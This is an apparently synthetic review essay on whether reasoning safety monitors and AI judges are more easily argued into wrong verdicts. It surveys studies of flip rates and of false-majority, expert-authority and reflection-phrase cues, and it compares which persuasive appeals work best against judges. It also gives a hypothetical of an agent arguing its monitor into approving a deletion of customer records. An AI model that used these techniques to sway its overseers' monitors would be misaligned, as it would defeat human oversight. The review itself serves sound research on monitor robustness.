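# Whether safety monitors that reason are easier to argue into wrong verdicts

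## What safety monitors do, and when a changed verdict is a mistake

A safety monitor is a model that decides whether a text or an action is acceptable under a policy. Companies that offer chatbots use monitors to screen both what users send and what the chatbot answers. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software, also need their actions checked, because they can do damage without writing anything objectionable. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), for example, a small model checks an agent's chosen actions before they run.

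Some safety monitors return a verdict immediately, while others write out their reasoning first. Several research groups have built monitors that reason because they believe step-by-step thinking makes verdicts more accurate. But someone who wants harmful material approved can add arguments to it, and a monitor that works through those arguments in writing may be more easily persuaded by a bad one. Alternatively, writing out its reasoning may help the monitor see that the argument is bad. Finding out which is true requires a way to count how often arguments change a monitor's verdict, and a way to tell mistaken changes from justified ones.

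### What goes in and what comes out

A monitor receives a case and some form of policy. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes a chatbot case as x = (p, a), where p is the user's prompt and a is the chatbot's answer, if there is one. The monitor decides up to three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied or refused, and whether the answer is harmful. Asking about refusal separately keeps a refusal of a harmful request from counting as a violation. Cases involving agents are longer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that receive a written policy and an agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it did, and return "safe" or "unsafe".

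Ordinary software then turns the monitor's output into an action. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one vendor's rules for its experiments. These rules block a message if the probability of a hazard is at least 0.70 and send it to review if the probability is between 0.35 and 0.70. A persuader therefore only has to get the probability below a threshold and doesn't need to convince the monitor that the message is harmless.

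### Two ways to reach a verdict

A single-pass classifier runs the input through its network once and computes a score σ(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate that the case is harmful. It then compares the score with a threshold τ:

flag x if σ(x) ≥ τ

A reasoning monitor takes two steps. It samples a reasoning trace r, a passage in ordinary language, from the input. Then it samples a verdict y from the input and the trace together:

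r ~ P(r | x), then y ~ P(y | x, r)

Sampling here means drawing each next token (roughly a word) at random from probabilities the model has computed, so the same x can yield different traces and sometimes different verdicts. Each token needs another pass through the network. Na estimates that a trace of around a hundred tokens, from a model three times the classifier's size, takes about a hundred times as much computing.

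The formulas also show how an argument can affect the verdict. In a single-pass classifier, persuasive text inside x can only shift the score. In a reasoning monitor, it can shift the verdict both directly and through the trace. But the trace may also contain an objection that defeats the argument, and the formulas don't show which outcome is more likely.

Many language models can serve as either single-pass classifiers or reasoning monitors, depending on whether the developer has them write reasoning before the verdict. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for moderation, returns only a label, so it is a single-pass classifier even though it is a language model.

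### Typed decision models

Purpose-built classifiers answer only the questions their makers trained them on, such as whether a text falls under a fixed list of hazards. Typed decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, let the customer write the question. They take that question and a description of the case, and return probabilities without generating text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe announced Jev on September 15, 2026, as the first public member of a family it calls System One models.

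*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes how software reads the output. For a yes-or-no question, the model gives a probability of yes, and the software counts anything above 0.5 as yes. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives a probability for each option. For a scoring question, it gives a position on a rubric, and the software takes the nearest level. Open models with the same interface appeared within weeks, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found six of them within sampling error of Jev's accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared fourteen typed decision models from various makers. These models are useful for research on persuasion because researchers can give the same question about the same material to a model that cannot write out reasoning and to one that can.

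### Why most of the evidence comes from AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of samples to evaluate, C is the context with its instructions and criteria, and R is the result, which can be a score, a ranking, a choice or a written rationale. A safety monitor fits this definition, with a single case as X, a safety policy in C and a label as R. The survey lists the monitoring of agents among the uses of AI judges.

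Researchers who study persuasion like using judges because large collections of questions with known right answers exist, so an experimenter can establish which verdicts were correct before anyone starts arguing. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, places such judges between conventional classifiers and human raters because they give a discrete verdict but can also explain, defend and discuss it.

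Judges are an imperfect stand-in for monitors. Many judges choose the better of two answers, whereas a monitor looks at one case, which somebody may badly want approved. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured how unstable one judge's pairwise choices were, and warns that instability would need to be measured separately for a judge that classifies single responses as safe or unsafe. Percentages from judges are much more useful as evidence about mechanisms and the direction of effects than as forecasts for a particular monitor.

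### Recall, false positives and flips

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Li and colleagues tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Both had a recall of 79%, but Jev's false-positive rate was 27% and GPT-6 Astra's was 15%. With 100 harmful requests, each recall figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

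Recall alone is not enough to compare monitors, because lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Na therefore fixes the false-positive rate at a small value α that an operator can tolerate, finds the threshold that produces it, and compares monitors by their recall at that point.

The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once someone adds persuasive text. Leaving out verdicts that were wrong from the start isolates the effect of persuasion, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) points out that the rate doesn't show the raw counts or the judge's overall accuracy. In that study, a flip rate of 77% meant that 36 of 47 initially correct verdicts flipped. The study therefore also reports accuracy over all cases, which for one judge fell from 76.3% to 47.0% under a misleading cue.

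### Verdicts that change by themselves

A judge that sees the same case twice sometimes changes its verdict, even when nobody has argued with it. Random sampling explains part of this, and developers can suppress it by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed each judge's version, set the temperature to zero and ran every comparison ten times. The main judge still changed about 5% of its verdicts, and the rate across four judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services run the models, for instance rounding differences when a server processes many requests in one batch, but did not isolate it.

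Other measurements are higher. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts on average, though the rate varied widely between questions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, 21.2% of individual prompt outcomes changed when the test was rerun with nothing altered, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. An operator who tracks only the overall score would miss nearly all of these changes.

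Typed decision models are steadier, but their verdicts still sometimes change. Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five such models and got the same choice 96% to 100% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev judged one set of exam answers five times and changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once. Every change was on a case with an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. A language model in the same study gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 repeated cases.

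Weng and colleagues put the correction into a formula:

excess flip rate = flip rate − rate of change on the identical input

They applied it to judges that saw the same safety policy in different words. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the wording changed, but it also changed 6.8% on identical input, and its excess flip rate over all equivalent rewordings was 1.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.7% of its verdicts on identical input but was more sensitive to wording, with an excess flip rate of 3.6%.

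Comparisons between designs need this correction, because without it the language-model judges will look more persuadable than they are. Li and colleagues found that Jev changed 0% to 1% of its verdicts on unchanged inputs, while the language-model judges changed 4.0% to 8.6%. If 5% of verdicts change under attack, that is no evidence that the attack worked on a judge that changes 8% without one. On Jev, almost all of that 5% would come from the attack.

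The baseline also has to come from the same cases as the persuasion test. *Jagged Judges* selected borderline cases, where verdicts change more easily. Flip rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 points lower on an unselected sample from one of its datasets.

### Evidence, instructions and arguments

A verdict that changes by more than chance may still have changed for a good reason. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of customer records, and the monitor refuses because the policy forbids destroying the only copy of customer data. The backup system's log then arrives and shows a complete second copy. Given this new evidence, the monitor should approve, and an experiment that scored the change as a defeat would be wrong.

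Suppose instead that a note inside the folder orders the monitor to approve the deletion. This is an injected instruction, which is text in the judged material that gives the monitor an order, and it has no bearing on whether a second copy exists. Or suppose that the agent's request argues at some length that records this old hardly count as customer data. This is an embedded justification, an argument within the judged material that offers the monitor a different reading of facts it already had, without adding new ones. Filters that look for orders will miss it, and so will a fact-checker, because it contains neither an order nor a false statement.

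But an outsider can make up evidence, such as a backup log. Wang and colleagues deal with this by defining a change of verdict as legitimate only if it traces back to a change in the facts by someone with the authority to make one. They count any other change as manipulation, even one that follows when an anonymous commenter points out a genuine mistake. The defence they build on this definition would send such comments through an authorised reviewer first.

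Their rerun of an earlier published attack on Jev shows how much the distinction matters. The attack changed 125 of 221 correct decisions, a success rate of 56.6%. But it was allowed to add facts, and it did so in 99 of the 125 successes. Only 24 passed a check for new facts and other violations, which lowers the rate to 10.9%. In the other 101, the changed decision may have been a sensible answer to what was now a different case.

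### The invariance test

Rational choice theory supplies the standard for cases where nothing relevant has changed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who studied how framing affects decisions, called it invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Wang and colleagues turn this into a test. The correct decision is D = R(F), where R is the rule and F the facts of the case. If the added text changes neither R nor F, D stays the same, so a correct verdict should not change. If it does change, the new verdict is wrong, and the experimenter knows this without needing anyone to label it.

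*Style Over Substance* (2026) asked safety judges for verdicts on the same content in different wrappers, which changed only the presentation. The same wrapper on the same replies flipped 19.9% of one judge's verdicts and 0.4% to 3.5% of the others', so the weakness lay in that judge. According to human labels, 90 of 100 flips were errors.

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the original verdict was correct. Pressure can also move a judge from a wrong verdict to the right one, and *Jagged Judges* counts changes in both directions. Under scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label, and 70% did when a second model adapted its arguments as it went. The rest were improvements, so persuasion did more harm than good on balance.

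People can disagree about whether the facts or the rule has changed. Li and colleagues describe an addition to harmful requests that made the whole message ask for something milder. It got more than half of GPT-6 Astra's blocked requests through. They don't call these verdicts outright mistakes, because the judge may be correctly rating the answer that the message now asks for. Vague policies cause a similar problem, since one reader may see an argument about what a rule means as interpretation, while another sees it as a change to the rule.

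A useless monitor can also pass the invariance test. For example, one that returns "unsafe" for every input never changes its verdict. Weng and colleagues guard against this with a second test, in which they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one and checked that verdicts changed. Between 32% and 71% of them changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges' verdicts did depend on the policy.

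### Easier to persuade, and still better

Suppose that two monitors face the same 100 harmful cases, each with an argument for approval attached. The figures are invented.

| | Single-pass classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without any argument | 60 | 90 |
| Flip rate under argument | 10% | 20% |
| Lost to argument | 6 | 18 |
| Still caught | 54 | 72 |
| Missed in all | 46 | 28 |

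The fourth row follows from a short formula:

share caught under pressure = recall × (1 − flip rate)

Persuasion flips the reasoning monitor's verdicts twice as often as the classifier's, but the reasoning monitor still misses far fewer cases. Its flip rate would have to reach 40% for it to catch as few cases as the classifier (90 × 0.6 = 54). With a recall of 65% instead of 90%, it would catch 52 cases, two fewer than the classifier.

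This formula should use the raw flip rate, because harmful cases that get through by chance still count as misses. Any claim about the argument's effect should use the excess flip rate instead. The calculation also assumes that both monitors have the same false-positive rate and that the added text never causes a monitor to catch something it had missed.

The comparison also assumes a single attempt per case, and allowing more attempts can change the ranking. If an opponent can resubmit each case and every attempt has an independent chance of success, the share caught after k attempts is recall × (1 − flip rate)^k. The reasoning monitor still catches more cases after three attempts, 46 to 44, but fewer after four, 37 to 39. Real attempts are not independent, because cases that flip once tend to flip again, so the reasoning monitor would normally fall behind later or never. Still, a monitor's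 flip rate matters more when opponents can try more often.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The cleanest way to study how reasoning affects a monitor is a same-base comparison, which keeps the underlying model and the data fixed and changes only whether the model reasons before its verdict. Na trained two versions of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B on the same 127,465 examples, with the same optimiser and schedule. One version learned to write a reasoning trace and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict.

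Monitors also differ in size, and size is hard to separate from reasoning in the products available, because single-pass classifiers tend to be small and the best-known reasoning judges are large. Subramanian separated the two by comparing Kev-4B, a typed decision model with four billion parameters, with a language model of the same size and family, run first without reasoning and then with it. In that trial, the small model's weakness at checking correctness came mostly from the lack of reasoning rather than from its size.

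A monitor may receive an agent's action alone or with the agent's justification for it. Both that justification and the monitor's own trace can be called "reasoning", but an experiment that only adds the justification tests exposure to argument, not whether the monitor should write a trace. Separating the two effects requires testing one base model in four conditions, with and without a trace, and in each case with and without the justification. The effect of reasoning on persuadability is then the excess flip rate with a trace minus the excess flip rate without one.

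Studies of commercial judges seldom allow that subtraction. *Jagged Judges* ran nine commercial judges in their default settings, which meant reasoning was off for every OpenAI and Anthropic model and on for both Google models. A gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning judges could therefore also reflect differences between companies. Only xAI's Grok-4.1, which was tested with and without reasoning, comes close to a fair comparison.

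## The case that reasoning makes a monitor easier to persuade

The case against reasoning monitors is that they can copy an embedded justification into their trace. For example, the agent seeking to delete old customer records argued that they hardly counted as customer data. A reasoning monitor will normally write that argument down in order to weigh it. The trace then contains the agent's claim, often reworded as if it were the monitor's own. The claim therefore counts twice, because the monitor bases its verdict on both the case and the trace.

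Later steps can build on a false premise. If the old records aren't customer data, the rule about customer data doesn't apply, and if no rule applies, the monitor should allow the deletion. Both inferences follow, but the records are customer data, so a monitor that checks each step against the one before it will find nothing wrong.

A monitor is easiest to persuade when it is unsure. If a policy is vague or the facts are technical, the monitor has little basis for rejecting a confident statement, and deferring to an expert or a large majority is often sensible. A long reasoning trace gives it many opportunities to move from doubt to deference. A single-pass classifier may also give the expert too much weight, but it can't generate further reasons to agree.

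Some simple algebra helps to locate the weak point in this case. Let q be the probability that the trace accepts the argument, a the chance of approval when it does, and b the chance of approval when it doesn't:

P(approve) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a monitor approves 90% of harmful requests when it accepts the argument in its trace and 5% when it doesn't (these figures are invented). If it accepts the argument 30% of the time, it approves 30.5% of the requests, and if it accepts the argument 10% of the time, it approves 13.5%. A single-pass classifier that approves 20% when given the same arguments would be safer than the monitor in the first case but less safe in the second.

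The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on q. A longer trace could raise or lower q, since it may also turn up an objection. The case against reasoning holds only if a model rarely re-examines a premise once it has adopted it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the false majority

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou et al., April 2025) compared AI judges that reason with closely related models that don't. It paired DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with the company's DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained to reason as R1 does. The fifth judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering.

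The judges worked on eight datasets of 100 questions each. Four were preference sets, in which the judges chose the better of two answers. The other four contained factual questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options and one correct answer. In the best-known test, the researchers added a false claim that most people favoured a wrong answer. On the preference set Emerton, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

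| Judge | Reasons first? | Emerton, no claim | Emerton, false majority | Average fall, four preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73% | 37% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70% | 25% | 32.5 points |
| R1-70b | Yes | 73% | 29% | 27.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 75% | 19% | 36.5 points |
| GPT-4o | No | 76% | 65% | 7.3 points |

The paper infers that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims, but the non-reasoning model lost more accuracy in seven of the paper's eight comparisons (two model pairs on four datasets). In the eighth, the gap was small: R1-70b lost 35 points and Llama lost 32. GPT-4o was by far the steadiest judge, so a judge can evidently resist a false majority without writing out any reasoning.

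On the factual questions, the same claim had little effect, and no judge lost more than ten points in any of the four subjects. After the researchers added the claim, R1 scored 80% to 82% and V3 scored 47% to 76%, depending on the subject, but most of that gap already existed.

Claims of expert authority did more damage to factual judgments, and the results differed between the two pairs of models. In maths, R1 fell only from 94% to 91%, while V3 fell from 60% to 33%. In history and psychology, R1 and V3 lost almost the same amount. But R1-70b lost more than Llama in three of the four subjects, including 32 points to Llama's 17 in history and 26 to 6 in psychology. This is the study's best support for the case against reasoning, because R1-70b and Llama share a base model. A judge can recompute an answer in maths but mostly has to remember one in history, which may explain why false claims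 of authority did more harm in history. A monitor applying a safety policy is closer to the history case, because it seldom has anything to recompute.

An irrelevant sentence, by contrast, affected the reasoning judges less. Attaching one to the correct answer on Emerton lowered R1's score by 12 points, compared with 30 for V3, and R1-70b's by 4, compared with 20 for Llama.

These numbers are imprecise. V3 scored 70% on the unaltered Emerton questions in one experiment and 54% in another. In the false-majority results, each reasoning model has exactly the same figures for history as for psychology, which looks like a copying error. Those results also show Llama losing 28 points of accuracy on a set where only 19% of its verdicts changed, which is impossible. The researchers ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, where some verdicts will change on identical input, but they didn't measure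 how often this happens. Differences of a few points therefore mean very little, though a fall of 36 points is too large to dismiss.

Newer models have superseded all five judges. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and R1 from January 2025, so the percentages can't be used to predict what a current judge would do.

### What the traces contained

Wang, Lou and colleagues also read some of the reasoning to see how a majority claim affects a judge, which the accuracy figures don't show. One question asked what a character called Corelli has a passion for, and both answers gave the same facts. In its reasoning, the judge first noted this and proposed to compare the answers for completeness. It then mentioned the majority's preference and supposed that it must have missed something. After that it began to favour answers that supplied context, a standard that suited the majority's choice, and concluded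 that this choice was better on the merits.

On a history question, R1 openly deferred to an invented professor who endorsed the claim that serfs abandoned farming after Tsar Alexander II freed them. R1's reasoning first noted that most serfs had stayed on the land. After it reached the professor's statement, the reasoning showed reluctance to contradict a professor, and R1 chose the professor's answer despite its own evidence against it.

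These examples match the steps of the argument closely, especially the last one. But they are illustrations, and the paper doesn't report how many traces followed this pattern. A trace also doesn't show whether the written steps produced the verdict or justified one the model had already reached.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, the same group (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) report that traces sometimes copy planted reasoning nearly word for word. They asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, for the energy of formation of phenol and attached a faulty calculation. The calculation used the entropy of phenol alone instead of the difference in entropy between phenol and the elements it forms from. In its trace, the model repeated the faulty step, wrote that it seemed consistent and built on it.

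The follow-up also argues that phrases imitating reflection make a judge overconfident. In one example, the judge's trace contained four expressions of doubt without the phrase and one with it. But in two of the three examples the paper prints of such phrases, the trace still reaches the correct answer, so a model that hedges less isn't necessarily wrong more often.

### Phrases that sound like thinking

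Wang, Lou and colleagues came across these phrases while studying the order of answers. R1 scored 85% on Emerton when the correct answer came last and 60% when it came first. They suspected that reasoning models treat the last thing they read as the conclusion and anything before it as preliminary thought. To test this, they separated the two answers with words that sounded like someone stopping to think. The words contained no information about either answer, but they pushed judges further towards the second one. The researchers called this "superficial reflection bias".

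V3 was more sensitive to order than R1, with 93% accuracy when the correct answer came last and 39% when it came first. It also responded to the inserted words. If the bias came from reasoning before the verdict, V3 shouldn't have had it. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's models share training data in which conclusions follow this kind of phrase, so even a model that doesn't write a trace learns the association.

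The follow-up tested the phrases on 17 models, including GPT-5, and provides the strongest numerical evidence against reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points on the most affected preference sets. Non-reasoning models kept about 10% more of their original verdicts than reasoning models did. DeepSeek-R1-32B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek built it from, but its verdicts were nearly 15 points less stable.

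But stability is a poor measure of persuasion here, because the judges again ran at a temperature of 0.7, and a model that samples hundreds of tokens before its verdict has many more chances to reach a different one at random. In a preliminary test on history questions, R1-70b changed 26% of its verdicts after the researchers inserted such a phrase, but its accuracy rose by three points. The phrase was supposed to favour the wrong answer, so most of those changes can't have been successful persuasion. Without a rerun on identical questions, nobody can tell how much of the 10% gap is more than chance would produce.

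OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, is more convincing evidence, because its accuracy fell by ten points in the same test while GPT-4o's fell by one. But R1 improved by four points and V3 by three.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also planted whole passages of fake reasoning for the wrong answer. Reasoning judges resisted these better than other judges on factual questions, but worse on preference questions. They attribute the second result to persuasive but unfounded narratives, which a judge can't check when a question has no factual answer.

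In this experiment, a brief endorsement of the wrong answer did the most harm. On preference questions, reasoning judges kept only 40% of their verdicts after a brief endorsement, compared with 60% after a longer passage that imitated second thoughts. This fits badly with the idea that a planted premise gains influence as the trace gets longer, because a worked-out false argument gives the judge more to build on and so should do more harm than a bare assertion. The researchers suggest that the longer passage contained checks of its own, which may have prompted the judge to check too.

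### Three remedies and a possible shortcut

Wang, Lou and colleagues tried three ways of making the judges harder to sway, all of which work by changing the prompt. The first was a set of warnings about specific biases, such as deferring to experts. The second gave the judge five worked examples of unbiased judging. The third asked it to reflect on whether it was biased, without naming any bias. They tested each on Truthy, a preference set, and on the chemistry questions. These are the average accuracies of the five judges under misleading claims:

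| | No remedy | Warnings | Examples | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Truthy | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| False authority, Truthy | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| False authority, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

Self-reflection worked best on chemistry, where it raised R1's accuracy under a false majority from 81% to 92%. This is some evidence against the view that more reasoning makes a model easier to persuade, because self-reflection works by asking the model to reason more.

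The gains from examples may overstate how much the examples improve judgment. With the five examples, Llama scored 80% on Truthy when told that a majority favoured the wrong answer, but it had scored only 68% without a misleading claim. If the examples had only removed the claim's influence, the score should have returned to about 68%. The claim always favoured the wrong answer, as did the majority claim in the printed example, so a judge with two options could do very well by learning to pick whichever answer the majority rejected. That habit would be harmful in real use, where majorities are often right.

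The group's later work makes the remedies look weaker. In the follow-up, prompts of this kind still raised accuracy on chemistry by as much as 10%, but asking reasoning judges to reflect lowered their accuracy on Truthy by up to 8%. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) then tested warning prompts on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 66% to 41%.

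Their alternative was to retrain the model so that relying on the claim would not help it. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and made the majority claim support the correct answer in half the training questions and a wrong answer in the other half. The model received a bonus for answering correctly when the claim was wrong and a penalty for following the claim to a wrong answer, but nothing extra for agreeing with a correct claim. It therefore could not do well by always following the majority or always contradicting it. Accuracy under misleading majority claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the model also became more accurate against false experts, which had not appeared in its training.

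The retrained model still wrote a trace before every answer, and the training rewarded it for doing so. A judge can therefore become harder to mislead while still reasoning in writing. The experiment didn't include a version trained without traces, so it can't show whether that version would have done even better.

### Appeals inside wrong solutions

In the experiments so far, the misleading text mostly sat beside the answers. Someone trying to get harmful material past a monitor would put the persuasion in the material itself. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths problems. GPT-4o wrote solutions containing mistakes, and human reviewers checked them. Fourteen LLM judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence in them.

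The appeals were of seven kinds, loosely based on Aristotle's three modes of persuasion. Some appealed to reason by claiming that most people agreed or that the judge had approved similar work before. Others flattered the judge, asked for pity or stressed the effort that had gone into the solution. The rest cited an expert or claimed that the solution reflected the judge's own values.

Appeals to consistency, which invoke the judge's supposed past decisions, had the largest effect. They raised the average score in 22 of the 24 combinations of four judges and six problem sets, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. Appeals to effort raised it in 23 combinations, but by less. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven. Combining two appeals raised scores more, by up to 10.6% for one judge on one problem set.

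An increase of 3.55% on a typical score of 3.5 is only about an eighth of a point, and the average leaves out the combinations where the appeal failed or backfired. GPT-4o, for example, gave lower scores on all six sets when a solution claimed majority support. A shift this small would change a monitor's verdict only if the case was already close to the threshold.

Larger models were sometimes easier to sway. The appeals succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 70B than against Llama 3.1 8B, and more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a better grasp of language may make a model more receptive to persuasion as well as better at judging.

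None of the 14 judges was a reasoning model, so the main results show that appeals can sway a judge, but not that reasoning is responsible. The researchers also asked one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to reason step by step before scoring. This tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive language often turned up in the judge's explanation of its score. This is the mechanism we would expect if reasoning makes a monitor easier to persuade, and the comparison uses the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

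However, the result is fragile because it comes from one judge on one set of 100 problems. The appeals had originally raised the average score there by 0.1% to 1.8%, or at most about 0.06 of a point. An instruction to ignore persuasion helped somewhat against appeals to consistency and pity, but not against appeals to effort or to the judge's own values.

An explanation can mislead a judge even when it isn't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images, varying the accompanying text while keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. An agent's sincere but mistaken account of its actions might therefore mislead a monitor as much as a manipulative one.

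The study also distinguishes between a judge becoming more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and a judge becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stricter threshold could offset the first change, but no threshold would fix the second.

### Small judges with a longer trace

If a judge's reasoning trace makes it persuadable, a longer trace should make it more so. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports the largest test of this idea. Small judges, with at most 14 billion parameters, decided whether answers from student language models were correct. In the short condition, a judge had ten tokens, enough for a one-word verdict. In the long condition, it had up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned before giving its verdict. Each condition covered 64,824 judgments.

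The researchers gave five of the judges six different personas, such as a strict examiner or a lenient one. They measured persuadability as the gap between a judge's best and worst accuracy across the personas. Strong judges' accuracy barely changed in the short condition, with a gap of 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

*SLMJury* then suggests that extended reasoning can make a judge more sensitive to personas, above all a weak one, since each additional token gives the persona another opportunity to steer the reasoning. Its main example is Phi-4-mini, whose gap grew from 1.06 points to 11.74. The full results are less tidy:

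| Judge | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, with reasoning | Effect of lenient persona, one word | Effect of lenient persona, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.06 | 11.74 | −1.29 | −1.10 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1.36 | −0.22 | −1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.49 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.39 | 0.30 | +2.15 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.49 | 6.15 | −10.20 | −2.44 |

The gap grew for three judges and shrank for two. One of the two was Llama 3.1 8B, by far the most easily swayed judge in the short condition, so reasoning doesn't always make weak judges easier to sway.

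Phi-4-mini's large gap comes mainly from the strict persona, which made it reject correct answers. Without that persona, its gap still grew, but only from 1.06 to 3.82 points. For a safety monitor, the equivalent mistake would be blocking harmless material, which is a problem but not what someone arguing for approval wants.

The lenient persona is closer to an argument for approval, because it instructs the judge to forgive errors. Reasoning reduced Llama's loss under this persona from about ten points to about two and a half, and made little difference to Phi-4-mini's. Only Phi-4 clearly lost more with reasoning, and its loss was just over one point.

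The source of the persuasion also differs. The personas were system prompts, which are instructions from the judge's operator, and an outsider who wants a monitor to approve something usually can't write those. A judge that follows its operator's request to be lenient is behaving quite differently from one that believes an argument in a student's answer.

The same study's error analysis bears more directly on whether reasoning makes a judge easier to persuade. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of answers correctly when it gave a one-word verdict, but only 85.5% when it reasoned. According to Laddha and colleagues, the errors clustered on answers where the student's working was partly right but the result was wrong. The judge followed the working, found the steps plausible and accepted the conclusion. They call this "reasoning sycophancy". Nobody had tried to persuade the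 judge, and it had been given the correct answer.

However, the prompt for a one-word verdict also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so a judge that obeyed would not have followed the student's working. Some of the 10.5 points may therefore reflect that instruction rather than the reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

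Laddha and colleagues also had judges debate one another. Three copies of Qwen3-4B gave separate verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and then reconsidered. When the copies initially disagreed, a copy with the correct verdict was persuaded by the others' mistaken reasoning in 35% to 40% of cases. Across all questions, the group was 0.8 points less accurate than a single copy. All the copies reasoned in writing, so the experiment measures how often such judges accept a bad argument but doesn't compare them with a single-pass judge.

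## The case that reasoning protects a monitor

A monitor that has worked out its own answer has a reason to look for a mistake when an argument conflicts with that answer. For example, one agent wanted to delete old customer records and argued that they hardly counted as customer data. A reasoning monitor can go back to the policy, see that its definition of customer data has no age limit, and reject the argument on that ground. A single-pass classifier can't go back, and it combines the request's confident tone and the policy's wording into one score, so the tone can outweigh the policy.

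Reasoning protects a monitor if it lowers q, the probability that the trace accepts the argument. Assuming that a monitor rejects a bad argument only when it finds the flaw, this takes an ability to find the flaw, a habit of looking for it, and a willingness to act on the result:

1 − q = P(able) × P(looks, if able) × P(acts, if it looks)

If each of the three probabilities is 90% (an invented figure), the monitor rejects 73% of bad arguments. If it looks only 20% of the time and the other two probabilities stay at 90%, it rejects 16%, and perfect ability would raise that only to 18%.

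### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning trace, so they allow a same-base comparison. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used three small ones, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to judge RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with a known better answer in each pair. They then took a sample of 1,000 items and changed something irrelevant to quality, such as the order of the answers or a claim about what most people preferred. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. These are the percentages for the 4B model:

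| What changed | All pairs, no thinking | All pairs, thinking | Safety pairs, no thinking | Safety pairs, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| False majority | 86.6 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Claimed author of an answer | 91.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
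| Worse answer padded out | 73.9 | 83.5 | – | – |

Thinking raised average consistency for every change, but it didn't help in every category. On the hardest chat pairs, naming a supposed author left the thinking judge slightly less consistent than the non-thinking judge, at 83.7% against 85.7%.

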